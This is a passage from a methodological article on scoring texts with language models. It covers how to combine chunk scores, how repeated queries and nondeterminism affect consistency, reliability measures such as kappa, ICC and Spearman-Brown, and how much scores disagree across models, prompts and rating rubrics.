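| Finding a planted passkey in texts above 4,000 tokens | 90 | 100 |
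| Finding another planted fact in texts above 4,000 tokens | 74 | 45 |
| Questions about stories | 65 | 27 |
| Questions about meetings | 51 | 25 |

The first row fits the idea that a maximum picks up a single decisive passage well. The second doesn't, possibly because Lyu and colleagues took the maximum separately for each position in the list, so the merged list mixes numbers from many chunks and doesn't represent any single chunk. Taking the maximum of chunk scores avoids this problem, so the table is weak evidence against using a maximum for text scoring.

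#### Using both rules at once

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, combined both rules in one measure to detect summaries containing claims that the original document doesn't support. For each sentence of the summary, a model estimated how strongly each sentence of the document supported it. They took the highest estimate for each summary sentence, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then averaged these across the summary.

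In their example, the three sentences of a summary have maximum support of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The third sentence is made up, and without it the mean would be 0.985. The mean is a sensible measure of how much of the summary has support, but the minimum, here 0.04, is better for checking whether any of it is invented.

Laban and colleagues also considered this measure "highly sensitive to extrema", since one wrong estimate can become the maximum. Their second version sorts all the support scores for a sentence into 50 bins and learns from 10,000 examples how much weight to give each bin. It distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent, 5 points above earlier methods. A researcher with a large enough validation sample could learn an aggregation rule for chunk scores in the same way, but a few hundred documents would be far too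 few to learn 50 weights.

#### When most chunks have no answer

In many documents, how the model handles irrelevant chunks matters more than the choice of aggregation formula. In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) split long documents into chunks, asked a model the same factual question about each chunk separately, and compared ways of picking one of the answers. Several methods scored the answers by how well their wording or meaning matched the question, but none reliably beat taking the answer from the first chunk that produced one.

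Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no answer for 36 percent of chunks in one set of questions, 51 percent in another and 79 percent in a third. In the first set, when at least two chunks produced an answer, the first answer was correct in 40.0 percent of cases and the answer closest in meaning to the question was correct in 22.9 percent. Nautiyal and colleagues conclude that most of the selection happens when the model returns no answer for chunks that lack the information.

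That can't be the full explanation, because the last answer would then be as good as the first. With an older model, the first answer was correct in 22.4 percent of cases in that set and the last in only 14.0 percent. Position apparently helped there, perhaps because the texts come from Wikipedia, where the main facts tend to be near the top. But position can't explain everything either, since the first answer still did at least as well as the methods that compared answers with the question in the third set, where the answers were spread almost evenly through the text.

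The study is about choosing an answer, so it can't settle whether to average scores. Scoring an earnings call by its first relevant chunk would also be a mistake, because that chunk would usually come from the prepared opening remarks. But abstention matters here too. If a model gives 0.2 to a chunk about office furniture when it should report that it found nothing, the error affects every rule in the first table. The prompt should therefore offer "no information" as an answer, and the researcher should store that answer separately from a score of zero. A useful check is to have people pick out 100 irrelevant chunks and then count how many the model scores anyway. A rate of 2 percent does little harm to a mean but, as calculated above, a lot to a maximum over 30 chunks.

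### Matching the rule to the claim

Researchers should choose the method based on the claim they want to make. "Managers sounded more optimistic" is about the whole call, so they should average all chunks, including neutral ones. "The party moved to the right on immigration" is about direction, so they should average only the relevant chunks and report how many there are. If the claim is that a party gave immigration more attention, the share of relevant chunks measures that directly.

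"The company announced a cut" is a claim about a single statement, so a suitable measure is the lowest chunk score, or a yes-or-no variable for whether any chunk falls below a threshold. These measures are easier to check than a mean because a person only has to read one chunk per document. Checking a few hundred documents takes a day or two and removes most false alarms, though it can't find announcements that the model missed.

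A model that scores a whole text in one prompt still has to weigh its parts, and the prompt rarely specifies how. A researcher can get an idea of the weighting by scoring a sample of documents both whole and in chunks, then regressing the whole-text scores on the mean and the extremes of the chunk scores. If the extremes get most of the weight, the whole-text score is a poor measure of overall tone, even if the prompt asks for overall tone.

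Any study that combines chunk scores should report how many chunks its documents have and how strongly that number correlates with the document score. Otherwise a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in content. For example, if earnings calls run longer in a recession because analysts ask more questions, the lowest chunk score will fall even if the typical answer is no gloomier than before. Part of that fall would be error, but part would be real, since managers who talk for longer have more chances to say something drastic.

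Researchers can take documents that people have found to contain nothing about the construct and check whether their extreme scores grow with the number of chunks. Any such growth is error. Researchers can also add the number of chunks to the regression as a control, preferably as a logarithm or as separate categories, because the bias rises quickly at first and then more slowly. But companies may hold longer calls because they have more to announce, so the control can remove part of a real effect. The paper should therefore show the estimate with and without it.

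## Does the model give the same score when asked again?

Every aggregation rule treats the chunk scores as fixed, but the model may score the same chunk differently when asked again. The scores from Jha and colleagues' two runs had a correlation of 98.68 percent, which suggests that repeating queries is hardly worth the money. In a 2026 study of stock scores, however, the scores from two queries about the same company on the same day seem to have agreed much less.

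### Why identical queries get different answers

The best-known cause of differing scores is sampling, the random draw of each token at temperatures above 0. Some services let the researcher fix the draws by supplying a *seed*, the starting number for the random number generator. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only this cause.

Identical queries often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software orders the additions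 according to the batch's size. The model's answer to one researcher therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

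Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, looked at which tokens change. They ran a small Qwen model on the same passages alone and in batches of 32, and compared its most likely token at 32,640 positions in the text. It changed at 62 of them, or 0.19 percent. In every case the original token had been at most about 5 percent more likely than the runner-up. Nothing changed when they ran the passages alone again. In another test, 320 tokens changed when the model used bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and none changed with a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computing.

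If the model answers with only a score, rounding should therefore matter only for texts on the borderline between two scores. A model that reasons before it answers has many more chances to diverge. If each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens would be 85 percent. Near-ties are not spread that evenly, as the 102 identical tokens about Feynman show. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a tiny difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought, though not necessarily to a different score.

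Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way to do this in SGLang, a free program for running such models. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, fixing the order of additions raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. Removing the variation makes a study exactly repeatable, but a borderline text still gets one of two nearly tied scores, and repeating the query no longer shows the researcher that it was close.

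The third cause is that the model itself changes, because companies update hosted models and eventually withdraw old versions. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, consider such models unsuitable for scoring exams consistently over the long term. They also compared GPT-4 with a Llama model that they had trained further, both at temperature 0. Only the Llama model's scores were perfectly consistent. The paper doesn't report the size of the difference or its cause. Variable server load could explain it, but the extra training may also have left Llama with fewer near-ties.

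Casabianca and colleagues recommend rescoring the same set of responses in every scoring period, as testing companies already do with human raters. Suppose a researcher rescores 200 texts, and the difference between a text's two scores normally has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.007, so a shift of 0.02 in the average score would be a fairly clear sign that the model has changed.

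### How to measure agreement between runs

*Exact agreement* is the share of texts that get the same score in both runs. The *run-to-run correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between texts. Its two common versions differ in whether a difference between the runs' average scores counts as error.

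| Measure | Formula | Detects a shift in level? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Texts with s₁ = s₂ / all texts | Yes |
| Run-to-run correlation | cov(s₁, s₂) / (sd₁ × sd₂) | No |
| ICC for consistency | V_text / (V_text + V_error) | No |
| ICC for absolute agreement | V_text / (V_text + V_run + V_error) | Yes |

Here s₁ and s₂ are a text's scores in the two runs. V_text is the variance of the texts' stable scores, V_run is the variance between the runs' average levels, and V_error is the variance of the random error.

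Suppose five texts score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first run, and each scores exactly 0.3 higher in the second because the company has updated the model. The correlation and the ICC for consistency are both 1, but exact agreement is 0 and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.69. If the researcher had scored the calls from before 2020 with the old version and the rest with the new one, managers would seem to have become more optimistic in 2020. A correlation alone can't rule out this error.

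Exact agreement has the opposite weakness, because it can be high when the scores carry almost no information. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to rate 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars. In one set of scores, 2,643 of the articles got three stars. Two runs with that distribution would agree on about 91 percent of the articles even if the model had handed out the stars at random. *Kappa* corrects for this:

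κ = (A − A_c) / (1 − A_c)

where A is the observed agreement and A_c the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

A researcher who averages several runs needs to know the reliability of the average. The *Spearman-Brown formula* calculates it from r, the correlation between two single runs:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

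R_k is the expected correlation between the average of k runs and the average of another k runs. The formula assumes that the random errors are independent and about equally large in every run. For example, if r = 0.6, the average of three runs has a reliability of 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 students' answers to science questions three times each. GPT's scores had an ICC for consistency of 0.977, yet two runs gave exactly the same score only 36 percent of the time. One reason for the gap is that 0.977 is the ICC for the average of three runs. The ICC for a single run was 0.935, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to 0.977 for three. The other reason is that each score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4, so a change in one rating was enough to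 break exact agreement. The typical difference between runs was only 0.24 points on the 0-to-4 scale.

All these measures also depend on how much the texts differ. If stable differences between companies have a variance of 1.5 and the random error has a variance of 0.1, two runs correlate at 1.5 / 1.6 = 0.94. Within a single industry, the stable variance might be 0.3, which lowers the correlation to 0.75 even though the model is just as consistent. Jha and colleagues' main regression compares each company with itself over time, so the 98.68 percent correlation across all calls probably overstates the reliability of the changes within each company that the regression uses.

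### Fifty runs over fifty days

The largest test on financial texts is *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025). Wang and Wang gave three OpenAI models five kinds of task (classification, sentiment, summarizing, answering questions and prediction). They repeated each task 50 times at temperature 0 between December 2024 and February 2025, which produced more than 3.4 million outputs. The table shows kappa where the model chose a category, and the average percentage difference between two runs where the result was a number.

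| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence look ahead? (kappa) | 0.93 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Central bank sentence, five classes from dovish to hawkish (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Sentiment (kappa) | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | not tested |
| Direction of future earnings (kappa) | at least 0.97 | at least 0.97 | at least 0.97 |
| Amount of future earnings (difference) | 9.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
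| Length of answers to analysts' questions (difference) | 14.9% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Length of summaries (difference) | not tested | 8.5% | not tested |

The models were very consistent when they chose between two or three categories and less so with five categories or an open-ended number. Their summaries also hardly changed in meaning. Newer models weren't always more consistent, since GPT-4o-mini was less consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the central bank sentences.

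That five-class task comes closest to scoring a text on a scale. In it, 56 percent of sentences got the same label in all 50 runs, compared with 96 percent for GPT-4o-mini on the yes-or-no task. But requiring the same label in all 50 runs is a strict test. Kappa is also strict, because it counts a change from "dovish" to "mostly dovish" as heavily as one from "dovish" to "hawkish".

Wang and Wang attribute the variation to the models' random choice of tokens, and used a different seed in each run to capture it. But a seed should make no difference at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Most of the variation they measured probably came from rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are, plus any updates to the models during those weeks. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current models, which don't allow a temperature of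 0. Scores from those models also vary because of random sampling, and a researcher has to measure by how much.

#### What averaging a few runs gains

To test averaging, Wang and Wang drew small random groups from the 50 runs and combined the results in each group, using majority vote for categories and the mean for numbers. They did this 50 times for each group size and measured how well the combined results agreed. Of the central bank sentences, they kept only those on which the runs had disagreed.

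Most of the gain in consistency came from the first few runs. Combining three to five runs raised the share of results that matched a sentence's most common label from about 86 to 94 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 82 to 91 percent for GPT-4o-mini. For summaries, the average difference in length fell from 8.5 percent with single runs to about 3 percent with five and 1.5 percent with twenty.

The 1.5 percent difference that Wang and Wang report between averages of 20 runs is slightly too low. The two groups of 20 come from the same 50 runs, so they share eight runs on average and agree partly for that reason. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 runs should reduce a difference of 8.5 percent to 8.5 / √20 = 1.9 percent, and the overlap lowers this to 1.5 percent. Two groups of five share only half a run on average, so the advice to average a few runs still holds.

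Majority voting made one model more accurate and another less accurate. Wang and Wang compared the combined sentiment labels with those of human experts, using only sentences on which the model's runs disagreed. With a few runs, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.75 to 0.84. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from about 0.28 to below 0.23 as they added runs. Wang and Wang suspect that older models have more rigid boundaries between categories, but the reason may simply be that voting favors a model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model picks the right one of two labels 70 percent of the time, a majority of five runs is right 84 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time.

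### The stock scores

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked an AI model every trading day to search the web and rate about 1,000 large American stocks from −5 to +5. To check whether the ratings were random, they queried it about 350 times for each of 30 stocks, spread over several dates. They then randomly split each stock's ratings for each day into two halves and correlated the halves' averages. The correlation was 0.942, and they conclude that the noise is negligible.

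The variation between runs is negligible in an average of many ratings. But Chen and Pu's main analysis uses one rating per stock per day, and these single ratings correlated at only 0.629 with the averages of the repeated queries. A single rating's correlation with a nearly error-free average is about the square root of the correlation between two single ratings, so two single ratings of the same stock on the same day would correlate at only about 0.4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about 25 such ratings has a reliability of 0.94, which would fit Chen and Pu's figure if each half contained about 25 ratings.

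This estimate is rough, partly because 0.629 is a rank correlation and 0.942 is not. The single ratings may also come from a different time of night, with different news online. Still, both figures are for the same model, and the lower one applies to the study's data. A split-half correlation is informative only if the paper also reports how many runs went into each half.

Some of the variation has causes other than random error in the model's judgment. The model ran its own web search for every query, so two ratings could rest on different articles. Chen and Pu also always used the latest version of the model, which they don't name. A researcher who supplies a fixed text to a fixed version avoids both problems and should get more consistent scores.

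### Consistent scores can still be wrong

No measure of agreement between runs can detect an error that recurs in every run. Suppose differences in the construct contribute a variance of 1.0 to the scores of a set of texts, systematic error contributes 0.5 and random error 0.1, and the three are unrelated. The systematic error might come from a model that gives higher investment scores to companies whose managers sound confident. Two runs share everything except the random error, so they correlate at

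(1.0 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.94

That would pass as excellent reliability. But the construct accounts for only 1.0 / 1.6 = 62.5 percent of the variance. Averaging k runs divides only the random part by k:

| Runs averaged | Correlation with another such average | Share of variance from the construct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 65.2% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 66.2% |
| Endlessly many | 1.00 | 66.7% |

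Ten runs cost ten times as much as one but raise the construct's share of the variance by less than four percentage points. If random error had a variance of 1.0 instead, the first two runs would correlate at only 0.6, and the construct would account for 40 percent of the variance in a single run. Averaging ten runs would raise that to 62.5 percent.

Wang and Wang's comparison with human experts illustrates the difference between consistency and accuracy. On financial news sentences where only half of the experts had chosen the most common label, the models repeated their own label about 97 to 98 percent of the time. Wang and Wang take this as a sign that models are more consistent than experts, but they compared one model with itself and several people with each other. It would be fairer to ask the same expert twice, or several different models once each. The models' consistency is also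 a drawback for researchers who use disagreement between runs to find difficult texts, because they would miss most of these ambiguous sentences.

In the study of research articles, the most consistent prompts were among the worst at matching a human expert's ratings. When the same prompt was repeated, the share of articles whose score changed ranged from 0.6 percent to 29.3 percent, depending on the prompt. The average of ten scores had a rank correlation with the expert's ratings of only 0.17 for the most consistent prompt, compared with 0.38 for the least consistent. The least consistent prompt allowed scores between whole stars, which could reflect small differences between articles but also changed more easily from run to run. The human ratings all came from one person, which limits what the correlations can show about quality, but every prompt was compared with the same ratings.

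### Why averages can rank texts that single scores can't

As well as reducing noise, averaging scores on a coarse scale can separate texts that usually get the same score. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* gives an example of four articles that deserve four, three, two and one stars. The model usually gives each one three stars, but the averages of five runs are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. These averages put the articles in the right order, although only the second matches the score the article deserves.

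If the model gives four stars with probability p and three stars otherwise, the average of many runs approaches 3 + p. The average shows how close the model was to giving the higher score, which a single run cannot show. This information is lost at temperature 0, where an article with a 40 percent chance of four stars and one with a 5 percent chance both get three stars every time. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore makes the scores more consistent but can make the ranking worse.

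Some services report the probability of each possible token, so the researcher can calculate the average score from a single query. For GPT-4.1 mini, scores calculated this way had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with 0.40 for the scores the model returned.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), a study of Swedish medical proposals, averaged five runs for the same reason. It describes the scores as mostly wrong but the rankings as often useful.

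*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 2,267 British proposals, with up to ten differently worded prompts for each. The best model, again Gemma 3 27B, reached an average rank correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its scores were too high and too close together. In one funding call, the reviewers' average was 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the model's was 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Rescaling would correct the average and the spread but wouldn't improve the ranking.

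Two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24, which limits how well any score can match their average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.49, so even a score that perfectly captured what reviewers have in common would correlate with that average at only √0.49 = 0.70. The model's correlation of 0.26 is far below that, so disagreement among reviewers explains only part of the weak result. Much of it must come from the model or from its input, which included only two sections of each proposal.

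### When repeats are worth their cost

A pilot with two runs of about 200 texts shows how much there is to gain. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for k gives the number of runs needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Correlation between two single runs | Runs needed for 0.90 | Runs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 13 |
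| 0.40 | 14 | 29 |

The pilot should use the final document scores. A plain mean over 30 chunks already averages 30 random errors, so repeating the queries adds little. Repeats help more when the score comes from a single prompt or the most extreme chunk, because it may then depend on one judgment. If the study compares companies within an industry, the researcher should also calculate the correlation within industries.

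With a cheap model, cost rarely rules out repeated scoring. Scoring Boustanifar and Mansouri's calls ten times would cost about $10 with Claude Haiku 5.5, but $750 to $1,000 for the input alone with Claude Fable 5.2. Once two runs correlate at 0.94, the money for eight more is better spent on paying people to score a validation sample, because repeated runs can't reveal systematic error.

Running every text twice and adding runs only where the scores differ saves money but misses many borderline texts. If the model gives a text one score 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, two runs agree in 52 percent of cases.

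Several runs also give a researcher several chances to find a significant result. Wang and Wang call reporting only the favorable runs "G-hacking", where the G stands for generative AI. They consider the risk low for classification and sentiment, where the runs hardly differ, and higher for tasks such as numerical prediction with weaker models. To prevent this, researchers can decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine them, and report both decisions.

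### Varying the prompt between runs

Some systematic error comes from the exact wording of the prompt. "Rate this article" and "grade this article" mean the same thing, but the model may consistently respond to them slightly differently. Averaging scores over several wordings reduces this part of the error, while repeating the same prompt does not.

In the earlier example, suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 in systematic variance comes from the prompt's wording. Ten runs with the same prompt do not reduce this 0.2, and the construct accounts for 66 percent of the variance. Ten runs with ten different wordings reduce the 0.2 to 0.02 and the random error to 0.01. This raises the construct's share to 1.0 / 1.33 = 75 percent, which is higher than any number of runs with the same prompt could achieve. The remaining 0.3 of systematic variance comes from the model's response to the text under any wording.

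The gains in the research-article study were smaller. With Gemma, averaging ten scores from a mix of equivalent prompts gave a higher correlation with the human ratings than averaging ten scores from one prompt. This was true in 15 of 16 sets of prompts, and the exception had many missing scores. A typical improvement was from 0.35 to 0.37. In 11 of the 15 sets, the mix also beat the best single prompt, which is useful because a researcher without a benchmark can't tell which prompt is best.

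The gains look much larger for other models. Llama 4 Scout's average correlation was 0.19 with one prompt and 0.45 when the researchers averaged the scores from all 58. But they ran each prompt only once with these models, so they compared a single score with an average of 58. Running the same prompt 58 times would probably have produced some of the improvement. Only the Gemma results separate the effect of varying the wording from the effect of averaging more scores.

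Varying the wording of the prompt can also recover missing scores. With some prompts, Gemma began to write a review instead of returning only a number as instructed, and it did so for the same article in all ten runs. A different wording often produced a score.

Variations in the wording of the instruction must not change the construct. "How much does the company plan to invest?" and "How optimistic is the company about investment?" are different questions, and an average of their scores measures neither planned investment nor optimism. It is safer to write five to ten versions that share one fixed definition of the construct, and have a second person check that they mean the same thing, before the model scores anything.

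## Do scores survive a change of model, prompt or rating scale?

On a call with analysts in November 2024, Best Buy's managers discussed how import tariffs might affect the company. Boustanifar and Mansouri had language models score the political risk in that call from 0 to 1. OpenAI's model returned 0.75, with the tariffs as the stated reason. Alibaba's Qwen returned 0, although its justification also mentioned the tariff discussion. The other models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.70.

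Both models found the passage, but only one counted tariffs as political risk. Repeated runs of one model can't reveal this kind of disagreement. The researcher has to change part of the setup, such as the model, the wording of the prompt or the rating scale.

### Seven models score the same calls

In a September 2026 study, Boustanifar and Mansouri changed only the model. They used one inexpensive model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0. Each model scored the managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024 on thirteen measures, including sentiment, climate risk and aspects of corporate culture such as integrity and teamwork.

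The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.52 across the measures. It was highest for sentiment (0.85) and lowest for the specificity ratio (0.23), which is the share of a text's words that name something specific, such as a person, a date or an amount of money.

Each model scored each call only once per measure, so some of the disagreement is random error. But if random error were the only cause, repeated runs of the same model would also correlate at about 0.52, which is much less agreement than Wang and Wang found between repeated runs at temperature 0.

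The published correlation of 0.52 for political risk makes the models look more alike than they were, because it covers only five of the seven. Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded Anthropic's model and Qwen from their analysis of this measure. Those two gave a score of exactly 0 to more than 99 percent of the calls, while each of the other five scored 12 to 42 percent of the calls above 0.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify doubtful scores. About 30 percent of all scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80. When both models in a pair reported at least their usual confidence, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

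The models may have disagreed because some calls are ambiguous. If so, analysts and investors should also disagree more after those calls, but Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement and the spread of analysts' forecasts, trading volume or share price volatility. This is weak evidence against ambiguity, because they averaged the disagreement over all thirteen measures, and a call can be unclear about teamwork without giving anyone a reason to disagree about next quarter's earnings.

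### Why averaging helps rankings more than levels

To separate the sources of disagreement, Boustanifar and Mansouri split each score into four parts:

score = overall average + call effect + model effect + remainder

The call effect is how high or low a call scores across all the models, and the model effect is how high or low a model's scores are in general. The remainder combines random error with differences specific to one model and one call, such as Qwen's zero for Best Buy. On average, calls account for 34 percent of the variance, models for 33 percent and the remainder for 32 percent.

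Two coefficients then show how reliable the average of k models is:

G = V_call / (V_call + V_rest / k)

Φ = V_call / (V_call + V_model / k + V_rest / k)

Here V_call, V_model and V_rest are the variances of the three effects. G measures the reliability of rankings, and Φ measures the reliability of levels. For a single model (k = 1), G and Φ equal the intraclass correlations for consistency and absolute agreement, respectively, calculated across models instead of runs.

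| Measure | Average rank correlation | Variance: call | Variance: model | Variance: remainder | G, seven models | Φ, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 59% | 10% | 31% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
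| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34% | 33% | 32% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

If one of the seven models scores every call 0.21 lower than the others do, the average of the seven falls by 0.03 for every call and the ranking doesn't change. But replacing that model with one that scores higher would raise the level for the whole sample, which is why V_model appears in Φ and not in G. At a threshold of 0.80, averaging seven models gives reliable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures but reliable levels for only five.

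Solving the formulas for k gives the number of models needed to reach 0.80. Uncertainty requires 4 models for rankings and 16 for levels, while integrity requires 9 and 28. The specificity ratio would require about 29 models for rankings and 100 for levels, so averaging is impractical for that measure.

Many regressions use only the differences in score between texts, and G is the relevant coefficient for them as long as the same models score every text. The scores' absolute levels matter when a study treats 0.5 as the threshold for high risk, compares its average with another study's, or changes models partway through. Neither coefficient measures validity, because any error that all seven models share is part of V_call and raises both coefficients.

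### Asking a model to count words

Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models for a specificity ratio and, without the counting rule, a general specificity score. The models agreed much better on the general score, with an average correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.23 for the ratio. The ratio should have been the easiest measure, since its prompt listed the categories to count and told the models to divide by the total number of words.

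The models got both parts of the calculation wrong, the number of specific items and the number of words. The median number of specific items per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, though the models agreed somewhat on which calls contained more of them (a correlation of 0.43). The word counts were worse, ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice as many, and they hardly correlated between models (0.12). According to DeepSeek's answers, its word counts were estimates made by dividing the number of characters by 4.5.

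When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word counts with the true ones, the correlation between the ratios rose from 0.23 to 0.47. An ordinary program counts words exactly, so the model should only list the specific items. A precise definition would probably have helped more with Best Buy, where one sentence in the prompt could have specified whether tariffs count as political risk.

### Do the results of a study change?

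Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested whether the choice of model affects a typical finance result. For each model and measure, they ran the same regression of the company's share return around the call, after removing general market movements, on the model's score.

With all seven models, a rise of one standard deviation in the sentiment score was associated with a statistically significant increase in returns, of 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. For uncertainty, all seven estimates were negative and statistically significant, but the estimate from Anthropic's model (−1.1) was more than twice the size of those from Google's and DeepSeek's (−0.4). For both measures, tests rejected the hypothesis that the seven models' coefficients are equal.

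Other results depended on a single model. Climate risk was significantly related to returns only with Qwen's scores, and management clarity only with Llama's. The signs of the estimates differ between models, but no measure has a significantly positive estimate from one model and a significantly negative one from another. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Boustanifar and Mansouri's conclusion that three researchers using different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same construct. A single significant result can also occur by chance. With seven independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real relationship, at least one would be significant about 30 percent of the time.

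Newer models agree more, at least on some measures. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the September 2026 successors of their OpenAI and Google models. The correlation between the two companies' models barely changed for sentiment (from 0.91 to 0.92), rose modestly for management clarity (from 0.68 to 0.73) and rose most for the specificity ratio (from 0.37 to 0.61). Both new models' specificity ratios were also closer to those a conventional program calculates, because the models counted words more accurately, though some of their counts were still only half the true number. The older OpenAI and Google models had already agreed better than the average pair on all three measures, so this test is weak evidence about the other five developers' models.

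### Rating jobs instead of documents

Labor economists use language models to rate how much of a job AI could take over or speed up. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three models the same job tasks and the most widely used scoring rubric. The models agreed on as few as 57 percent of the labels. Average exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 3.6 times as high for the highest-scoring model as for the lowest. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Northwestern University, where two of the researchers are based, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

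Yin and colleagues then used the ratings to compare how outcomes changed over time in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between models. For counties, the estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but not significant with another's, so a researcher using only the second model would not have reported any harm.

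Three other studies found much better agreement on similar tasks:

- Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupation. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.
- *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The main model's average scores for occupations correlated at about 0.97 with those of each of two other models.
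- *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to score the content of jobs in a study of Chinese job advertisements. For exposure to language models, a single model's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.81.

Score levels varied more between models than rankings did in both *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* and the study by Henseke and colleagues. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the average score was 33 with one model and 29 with the other two. In the other study, the share of British jobs with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model, so Henseke and colleagues use only each job's rank in their analysis.

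That doesn't explain the result of Yin and colleagues, whose models also ranked jobs very differently. The rubric is a likelier cause. The standard rubric requires a single category for each task, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each category. When they gave one of their models the standard rubric, its ratings agreed with its own earlier ones at only 0.57, which was lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models under the new rubric. The standard rubric also asks whether AI would save half the time on a task, while the new one asks about a quarter, but changing that threshold alone left the rankings mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.90. So the form of the answer apparently mattered more than the choice of model. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving several models both rubrics.

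Agreement also depends on how different the rated items are. Jobs range from roofing to law, so they are easy to rank by manual skill, and a single model's scores for it in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* had an intraclass correlation of 0.92. The managers of S&P 500 companies probably sound much more alike on integrity. Averaging also raises agreement. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the correlation between models was 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks and 0.97 for occupations, which combine many tasks.

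Henseke and colleagues also compared several sources of variation within one study. The table shows how consistently a single rating ranked the 1,100 combinations when one feature of the process changed.

| What changed | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
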